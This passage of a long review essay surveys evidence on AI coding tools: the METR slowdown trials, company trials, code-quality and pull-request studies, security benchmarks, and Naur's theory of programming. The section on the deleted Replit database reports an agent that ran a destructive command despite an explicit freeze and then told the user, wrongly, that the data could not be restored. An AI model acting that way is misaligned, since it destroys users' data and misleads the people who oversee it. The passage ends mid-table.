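- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
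- The models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.
- The developers were too optimistic about AI.

The first four causes fit the rule in the previous section. Familiarity reduces H, the time the work takes by hand. Unwritten knowledge takes time to explain, which raises S, and unreliable output lowers p and takes longer to check. But the developers were free to do any issue by hand, so these four causes alone would hardly have slowed anyone who knew when to avoid AI, and the slowdown also needed the fifth.

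The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other possible causes and pointed against six, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups. They also mention preliminary evidence that, on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often get the core of an issue right but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. A developer who accepted such work would still have had to bring it up to the project's standards.

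### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had actually increased it by 19 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

The developers could generally tell which issues would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

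The developers may have judged by effort instead of time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and the recordings show somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers traded speed for ease.

That explanation would not account for an earlier trial in which developers underestimated how much AI sped them up. In 2022, GitHub had 95 developers write a simple web server in JavaScript, with or without its Copilot tool. Michels and colleagues report that Copilot cut the time by 56 percent. The participants estimated their gain at about 35 percent, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Because people can err in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount from their estimates would not reliably give the real speed-up.

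### METR's follow-up and the developers who declined

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. AI cut the time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by an estimated 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

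METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that developers keep out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 2 hours in 10, or 20 percent. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining eight tasks take eight hours by hand and seven with AI, so the measured saving is only 12.5 percent.

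METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, that would also lower the estimates, because the tasks they finished without AI would be the quicker ones. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people from joining. Other problems could make AI look better than it is. Some developers said they chose different kinds of task because agents were good at them, so a large time saving may mean a smaller gain in value. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

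Developers had held tasks back in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding large, open-ended new projects and tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19 percent slowdown may therefore apply only to the well-defined issues that developers were willing to submit.

Despite these problems, AI probably helped the returning developers more in the second trial than in the first. METR agrees, partly because of what participants said, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that in May 2026 METR published a survey instead of another trial. A survey doesn't require developers to give up AI, but it relies on the kind of self-report that was wrong in 2025.

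### Company trials

In the largest field trial, Cui and colleagues ran experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to Michels and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26.1 percent more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code showed little or none.

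The "tasks" were pull requests, sets of changes that a developer submits for others to review and add to the project. If hours and task size stay the same, 26 percent more tasks means 21 percent less time on each (1 − 1/1.26). But a developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each issue before the coin flip.

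Paradis and colleagues (2024) timed Google engineers on an assigned task in an internal trial. Becker and colleagues report that AI assistance made the engineers 21 percent faster, but they cite only the estimate.

| Trial | People | Tool | Work | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2022 | 95 developers | Copilot | A small web server, from scratch | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
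| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Copilot | Their usual work | 26% more tasks a week | 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Issues in their own mature projects | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Newer tools, including agents | Tasks in their own projects | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
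| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Newer tools, including agents | Tasks in their own projects, some of them new | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent, Aider running GPT-4.1, which edited their files. The other group used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but understood their code less well. The trial compared strong AI help with weak AI help, so it does not show the gain over working without AI.

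Anthropic ran another trial in January 2026, mainly to study learning. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers worked on exercises with Trio, a Python library. Michels and colleagues report that those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The best figures on agents in everyday company work are observational. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI had about 24 percent more pull requests accepted than the researchers estimate they would have had otherwise. Microsoft's engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so this is a gain over older AI tools, not over coding by hand. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents. They may have done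 so when they had more code to write, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule that out.

### New code and mature code

Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows developers down, on mature code. This would explain why developers using AI were much faster in GitHub's trial, where they wrote a program from scratch, but slower in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues also say their result is consistent with AI saving substantial time on small new projects.

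Part of the case rests on a misreading of METR's follow-up. Michels and colleagues treat it as showing a continued slowdown for the original developers, at 18 percent compared with 19 percent before. A minus sign in their table means that AI made people slower, but METR uses it for a reduction in time, so its −18 percent means that the developers took 18 percent less time with AI.

The follow-up points slightly against the conjecture. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones, yet they saved less time than the returning developers. This is weak evidence, because the intervals overlap a great deal and the two groups may have held back different tasks. The gains at Microsoft and in the trials by Cui and colleagues also seem to count against the conjecture, since most developers at large companies presumably work on existing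 systems, but neither study separated old code from new. Anthropic's exercises involved new code and showed no clear saving, though they were short.

The developer's familiarity with the code may matter more than the code's age. The two usually go together, because people who maintain an old project know it well. But a newcomer to an old project may gain from AI where the maintainer does not.

AI may also help less when the code is unusual. Nanochat was new in October 2025, but Karpathy found agents unhelpful because his code differed from what they usually write. They might be more helpful on an old website built in a standard way. None of the trials measured how far the required code departed from a model's default output.

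Michels and colleagues propose randomly assigning AI use on identical tasks in new projects and in projects five to ten years old. To separate the effect of a project's age from that of familiarity, the trial would need both newcomers and experienced contributors for each project. It would also have to be large. Lijo calculates that METR's 246 issues gave a standard error of 0.08 for the effect of AI on a logarithmic scale. If the same sample were split in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves would have a standard error of 0.16. To have the usual 80 percent chance of being detected, that difference would have to be 2.8 standard errors, or 0.45, which is a factor of about 1.6. A trial of METR's size could therefore reliably detect a contrast such as 25 percent less time on new code and 19 percent more on mature code (1.19/0.75 ≈ 1.6), but could easily miss a smaller one.

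### Other differences between the trials

The trials also used different models. GitHub's trial used a version of Copilot built on Codex, METR's first trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and its second included agents from late 2025. Newer models alone can't explain the results, because the oldest tool produced the largest saving. They could explain why the returning METR developers went from a slowdown to an apparent saving, but those developers also had more practice with AI by then and submitted different tasks. Nobody has given the same developers comparable tasks with each generation of models.

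Researchers also measure different things. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of productivity, of which nine timed tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, list 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a typical study uses only five. They conclude that AI can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer for every setting. Timing a fixed task shows whether people finish it sooner. A weekly count of output also includes work that people would otherwise not have attempted, which may be valuable, as Willison's small tools were to him.

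None of the trials in the table tested vibe coding in the strict sense. The METR developers had to produce code that their projects would accept, so their times include reading and correcting what the AI wrote. Someone who skips that work will appear faster. A trial can also miss the time spent fixing a pull request after review. In METR's first trial, this averaged 14.9 minutes with AI allowed and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

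### Which skills predict success

One laboratory study did test strict vibe coding, though it scored the results instead of timing the work. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, recruited 100 university students in Zurich who had taken an introductory computer science course. The students explored a small web application, such as a meal planner, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce or extend it. They could test the result and ask for changes but never saw the code. A grader scored three such tasks without knowing whose work it was.

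The students also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept. The table shows how strongly their computer science and essay scores correlated with success at vibe coding, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Skill | Correlation | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |

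Together, the two skills accounted for only about 21 percent of the variation in scores. Computer science added about twice as much as writing (12.5 percentage points compared with 5.9). The students never saw the code, so those stronger in computer science could not have gained their advantage by reading it. Perhaps they were better at breaking a program into parts or knew more precise words for what they wanted. When the prompts were graded separately, students who wrote clearer ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), which fits this explanation. Frequent users of language models scored somewhat lower, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

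In the study by Balepur and colleagues, by contrast, students' knowledge of web programming predicted how well they did with the limited chatbot but not with the agent. The tasks may explain the difference. Balepur and colleagues gave students a written list of requirements, which they could paste into a prompt, while Thorgeirsson and colleagues deliberately gave no written specification, so students had to work out what the program did and describe it themselves. Computer science may therefore help mainly with deciding what to ask for. A correlation can't show that taking a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding. The students in Zurich had all taken one, so their results are weak evidence about people who have never programmed.

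## What happened to vibe-coded software in use

A trial usually ends when the task is finished, but faults and awkward code can cause problems months later. Researchers look for these problems in the change histories of real projects. The histories rarely show whether anyone read the code, so most of this evidence is about coding with AI in general rather than vibe coding specifically.

### Projects before and after Cursor

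He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor context file and measured the projects monthly from January 2024 to August 2025.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. A simple comparison of the adopters before and after would credit Cursor with everything else that changed in those months, so the researchers subtract the change in the other projects:

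effect = change in adopting projects − change in similar projects

Suppose the adopters go from 100 to 150 commits a month, while the other projects go from 100 to 120. Subtracting the other projects' increase of 20 from the adopters' increase of 50 gives an estimated effect of 30 extra commits a month from Cursor. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. He and colleagues therefore chose comparison projects with similar activity over the previous six months, and found no significant sign that the groups were already diverging before adoption.

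In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it, rose by 30 percent on average and stayed high. Cognitive complexity, a score based on features that make code hard to follow, such as nested conditions, rose by 42 percent and also stayed high.

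Both measures are totals for a whole project, so they grow when the project does. Once the researchers adjusted for the amount of code and the speed of work, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher. Most of the extra warnings therefore came from the larger amount of code rather than from lower quality.

More complex code might partly explain why the speed gain disappeared. He et al. estimate that each 1 percent of extra complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 0.7 percent. A 42 percent rise in complexity would then reduce lines added by about 22 percent (1 − 1.42⁻⁰·⁷²), much too little to cancel the early surge. He et al. think many developers also lost interest and stopped using Cursor. Projects still showed a speed gain in months when somebody edited the Cursor file, a sign of continued use. This is weak evidence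 that continued use kept the speed up, because people edit every kind of file more in busy months.

### The same comparison for agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code, with data to November 2025. A project counted as an adopter from its first pull request by an agent. Agents were the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, while 117 had already used an AI editor.

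| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Complexity rose in all three groups, whether or not work sped up. The speed figures are less certain. Agarwal and colleagues included only adopters with at least ten agent pull requests, which favours projects that stayed busy after the agent arrived. In projects that already had an AI editor, the 95 percent interval for commits runs from 14 percent fewer to 23 percent more, so agents may have sped up work there too. Complexity in those projects was already significantly raised two months before the first agent pull request, which suggests that something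 other than the agent was partly responsible.

Written rules for agents may limit the damage. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links context files to a smaller drop in quality after teams start using agents, although teams that write such files may be more careful in other ways.

### The 441 percent rise in review time

Alongside the trials, Michels and colleagues cite a 441 percent rise in the time spent on code review with AI. The figure comes from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two when the most did. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* gives the exact figure, a 441.5 percent rise in the median time in review.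 A pull request that used to spend one day in review would now spend about 5.4 days.

Faros did not assign AI to teams at random and had no comparison group. Most teams used AI more over time, so the figure includes the effects of anything else that changed during those two years. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers cannot see which ones stayed the same.

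The figure measures how long a pull request remains in review, which probably includes time when nobody is looking at it, so it does not mean that reviewers worked five times as long. The mix of pull requests may also have changed. Faros reports that 31 percent more of them were merged (added to the project) with no review, and that the average pull request was 51 percent larger. If small changes increasingly skip review, the ones still reviewed will take longer on average.

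Some of the other increases look smaller after adjusting for output. Bugs per developer rose by 54 percent, but tasks completed per developer also rose by 34 percent. If the two averages can be combined, bugs per task rose by about 15 percent (1.54/1.34). Agents acting without a person's prompting opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests, so the data mainly describe developers using AI as a tool.

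### Which pull requests projects accept

Much of the research on agents' work in public projects uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents from late 2024 to mid-2025. Because these studies share the same data, they don't independently confirm one another.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed 489 popular Python projects to November 2025. The projects accepted 7,293 of 9,428 pull requests from AI coding agents, or 77 percent. The acceptance rate was 90 percent for Codex, 76 percent for Claude Code, 69 percent for Copilot, 54 percent for Cursor and 38 percent for Devin.

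This isn't a reliable ranking of the agents. A developer using Codex normally sees the result before opening a pull request, so the worst attempts never reach the project, while Devin opens pull requests from its own account. Acceptance rates also depend on the sample. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Copilot's at only 45 percent.

Projects also accepted more work from agents whose work they had merged before. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make software run faster. Projects accepted 37 percent of those from an agent they had never dealt with, and 70 percent of those from an agent whose work they had merged at least 20 times. The projects with more experience may have learned to use the agent well, or projects that like agents may accept more of their work and so build up a longer record.

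A rejection also doesn't always mean bad code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that the most common pattern is for a pull request to get little or no attention from reviewers before somebody closes it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7 percent of the rejected ones. Comparing pull requests by the same people helps with some of these problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same authors' other pull requests.

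### Reverts and later repairs

Developers revert a change when they undo it completely after the project has accepted it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found that developers reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17 and 0.90 percent. Developers reverted OpenHands's commits slightly more often than human ones, at 1.38 percent compared with 1.03 percent.

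Developers more often fix a fault than undo the whole change. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a fault introduced by an earlier one. They searched for fixes to the same files within 30 days, then had a language model judge whether each fix addressed the earlier change. In a sample they checked by hand, 90 percent of the fixes the model had confirmed were genuine.

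Of 4,505 accepted agent pull requests, 4.5 percent needed such a repair. Over a shorter period that allowed a comparison with people, 3.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.3 percent of people's needed one. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original pull request also opened about 70 percent of the repairs to it.

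Part of this difference may come from the kind of work agents do. Khosravani and Mockus report that 43 percent of the agent pull requests in AIDev add features, compared with 29 percent of the human ones. New features may well need more fixes than other changes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not adjust for the type of change when they compared agents with people.

Other measures don't show agents doing worse. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones, and found that the agents' were about as likely, or less likely, to introduce bugs. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests until the end of 2025 to see whether developers changed or deleted agents' code sooner than human code. At any given time, an agent's line that was still intact was 17 percent less likely than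 a human one to be changed next. That figure gives every pull request equal weight. When every line counts equally, a few enormous pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer significant.

Code may stay unchanged because it works well, but also because nobody uses it or developers are reluctant to touch it. These studies suggest that agent code accepted by popular projects in 2025 was roughly as durable as human code, though it may have had somewhat more early repairs. They provide little evidence about private tools that nobody reviews.

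### What remains in the code

Counting repairs misses faults that nobody has noticed. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, instead ran automatic checks on files before and after 302,600 commits labelled as AI work, across 6,299 projects. About 9 percent of the commits introduced problems, with an average of 17 per affected commit. The study did not compare these commits with human ones, and about 14 percent of the problems that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

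Nearly nine in ten problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common was catching errors too broadly, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a section that ignored every error while loading a data file. If the file were damaged, the program would carry on without reporting it. Karpathy had complained about over-defensive code in nanochat. These counts show that the problem was widespread, but not whether it is more common in AI-written code than in code written by people.

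AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed. Of the problems Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the project. Some of the others had been serious. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin used a variable that did not exist, so one function failed every time it was called. A maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

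Siddeeq and colleagues found that most comparable sources report higher long-term maintenance costs, but they graded this evidence as weak because some sources report the opposite.

### Who wrote the code, and with which model

Studies like these depend on labels that are often missing. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code by combining several kinds of evidence. Searching only for its official account, a common method, would have found 3.3 percent of them. Codex opened 814,522 of the pull requests in AIDev, but Khosravani and Mockus could identify only 843 of its commits. Which agents a study covers therefore depends largely on whether it uses pull requests or commits.

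Labels can also be wrong. When Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, they found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67 percent of them. A person had also contributed in another 22 percent, and had done everything in 6 percent. Code counted as human can be mislabelled too, because an unlabelled commit may come from a model. These errors tend to make the work of agents and people look more alike than it is.

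Adoption is not random either. Like the Microsoft engineers, teams may adopt agents when they have more code to write, and the extra code would raise complexity as well as output. Matching projects by past activity cannot account for this upcoming work.

The tools also changed during the studies. Cursor made its agent mode the default in February 2025, in the middle of the period He and colleagues examined, and users could choose among models from several companies. Their results are averages across these modes and models. Most of the agent pull requests date from 2025, so they predate the models people were using in late 2026.

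### Code that works but is not safe

A program can do everything its user asks and still let in an attacker. Suppose the expense page lets users upload receipts and saves each file under the name the user supplies. Uploading `lunch.jpg` works, but `../` in a file path means the folder above, so an attacker could use a name beginning with `../` to overwrite files elsewhere on the server. This weakness, called path traversal, was the most common security warning in the study by Liu and colleagues.

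*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real projects, covering 79 types of security weakness. In each task, an agent has to add a feature to a project whose developers once had to fix a security fault. The request contains no warning about the danger. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the code is secure.

On the 200 tasks in the benchmark's first release, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61 percent and secure code for 10.5 percent, so at most about one working solution in six was also secure. The tasks come from places where developers had already made a security mistake, so code for ordinary features should be secure more often. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the result does not show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

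The researchers tried several ways of telling the agent to write more secure code. These helped, but they reduced the share of working solutions by 7 percentage points. A vibe coder would notice the broken features but not the prevented attacks, and might well drop the security instructions.

Amplifying, which audited the tools that agents choose, also examined the agents' security defaults. It gave Claude Code and Codex six development tasks that didn't specify security settings, then ran 33 exploit tests on the results. An exploit test attempts an attack, so it produces fewer false alarms than a program that scans code for suspicious lines. Six tasks are too few to estimate how often agents write unsafe code in general. But omitting these settings from the tasks is realistic, because a user who doesn't know a protection exists won't ask for it.

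### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was vibe coding an application on Replit, a service that writes and hosts programs. He reported on X that on the ninth day the agent had deleted his production database, which held live data on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

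The model ran a destructive command despite an explicit instruction, then gave a wrong answer about recovering the data. The command could do damage only because Replit allowed the agent to change live data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

Reading the application's code would not have prevented this, because the agent ran the command directly. Lemkin had relied on a written instruction, which agents do not always follow. Only restricting the agent's access would have been dependable. He also hadn't checked beforehand whether he could restore a backup. A user can check what the agent has access to and whether backups can be restored without knowing how to program, but a beginner may not know to ask. The company selling the service is better placed to set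 safe limits.

### The exposed Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of its code. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. The exposed data included private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

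Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service that web pages can contact directly, using a key in the page that any visitor can find. Exposing this key is normal and safe as long as the database has rules about which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could see and change every record.

The vibe-coded application therefore worked as intended for honest users, and ordinary use would not have revealed the fault. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the model was asked for the rules and left them out, or whether nobody mentioned them. In either case, the owner put the site online without testing what a stranger could read. Somebody could have tested this without reading the code, by copying the key from the page and using it to request another user's records.

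## What people understand of code a model wrote for them

Without knowing how the program worked, Moltbook's owner could have tested what strangers were able to read. Changing a program usually requires knowing how it works, and in 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important part of this knowledge exists only in the programmers' heads. If he was right, people who never read their code should have trouble making it do something new. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much people understand of code that a model wrote for them.

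### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) calls this knowledge the programmers' "theory" of the program. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world, say why it is written as it is, and see how best to fit in a change. On the expense page, for instance, a programmer might have stored dates as plain text because a purchase belongs to the same calendar day wherever the user is. Someone who knew this would not convert the dates to Greenwich time when adding a chart.

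Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice, yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

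Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, and its death becomes visible only when it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He says rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. Jimmy Miller calls this part of the argument the "incommunicability thesis" and notes that it has received less praise than the rest.

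A few cases from industry can't show that something is impossible. But Naur also makes a weaker claim, that rebuilding a theory takes a lot of work and may produce a different one from the original, and this is enough to make predictions about vibe coding. A vibe coder has part of the theory, since he knows what a refund is and why it should reduce the monthly total, but he doesn't know how the code represents refunds. The program should therefore work well at first, later changes should look more and more like patches, and starting again should often be easier than repairing. Anderson's Django pages, which he rewrote after the model failed to tidy them up, fit this pattern. A model can rewrite an expense page in minutes, but starting again takes much more work when many people depend on details of the old program that nobody wrote down.

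### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code quickly to taking on a debt that has to be repaid later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces how other researchers have adapted the metaphor. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced "cognitive debt" in 2025, in a study of 54 people writing essays. Participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. In 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey used the same term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Oertel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ahmad of 621 student diaries for "comprehension debt", the C in the earlier calculation, though others may have used the term before.

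Losing programming skill is a different problem from not understanding a particular program. A skilled programmer can know nothing about a given program, and a programmer who understands one program well can still be losing the ability to write another. Oertel and colleagues define an individual's cognitive debt as understanding too little of a system to perform a specific task. By that definition, someone who uses an expense page for a week and then throws it away may never have any cognitive debt, even if they don't understand its code.

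### Learning a library with a chat assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. This is the Anthropic trial mentioned earlier, in which people with AI were not clearly faster. The researchers randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a chat assistant running GPT-4o. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

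The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. The quiz had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio, and participants could not use AI for it.

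The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 percent, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who coded by hand did better than about 77 percent of the AI group. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group that coded by hand had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned.

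Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
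| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people, the last three groups averaged 69 percent, about the same as those who coded by hand. But the people who asked questions may have been the stronger or more curious half of the AI group, whereas the hand-coding average includes everyone in that group, so the result doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to ask questions and others to delegate. The two people who scored 86 percent are far too few to support a recommendation.

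The trial measured how well people learned a library, which matters most to somebody who will use it again. A vibe coder who needs one timer may not care about learning the library. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

### Finding planted errors

In an experiment at the University of Rostock, Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understood particular programs. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each was given three short Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, calculating a grade, and calculating an invoice. They wrote one program alone and one with a chat model, Qwen3-32B. For the remaining task, they read only the description. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these three conditions.

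The experimenter then planted four errors in each participant's two programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a count that was off by one. Participants had to find them without running the code or using AI. They also searched for five errors in a program for the third task, which they had never seen. They didn't know about the test in advance.

| | Written alone | Written with the chat model | Never seen before |
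|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. Participants needed about 22 percent less time per error in code they had written alone than in code written with the chat model. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 to 38 percent, which nearly reaches zero, so the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. The difference between code written with the chat model and unseen code is much clearer, so prompting for a program and fitting the answer into a project evidently taught people something about it.

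The chat model saved about ten minutes of writing on these small programs, and the later search took 30 seconds longer, so it would take about 20 such searches to use up the time saved. But participants also missed more errors, and a single missed error could take up far more than ten minutes. Each program was a single method, and three participants who saw little or no difference at this size expected a bigger difference on larger programs. People also forget their own code, though, so the advantage of having written it might shrink over time.

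The test may exaggerate how much writing code helps people find real bugs in it. Participants said they found 59 percent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the chat model's code. Remembering the original helps when somebody else has changed a correct program, but it would not reveal a bug that the programmer wrote into the original.

Participants did not spend the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed that about the same number ran the program and its tests in both conditions. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Those who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the model's code took longer to find errors later. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and, as in the Trio trial,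 participants chose how to use the model.

### Has anyone tested agent-built code?

The Trio and Rostock experiments used chat assistants, but Balepur and colleagues measured understanding of code that an agent had written. Their 54 students built the noughts and crosses page, then each answered 12 questions about their own code. The students with the limited chatbot had written or adapted most of their code themselves.

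| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
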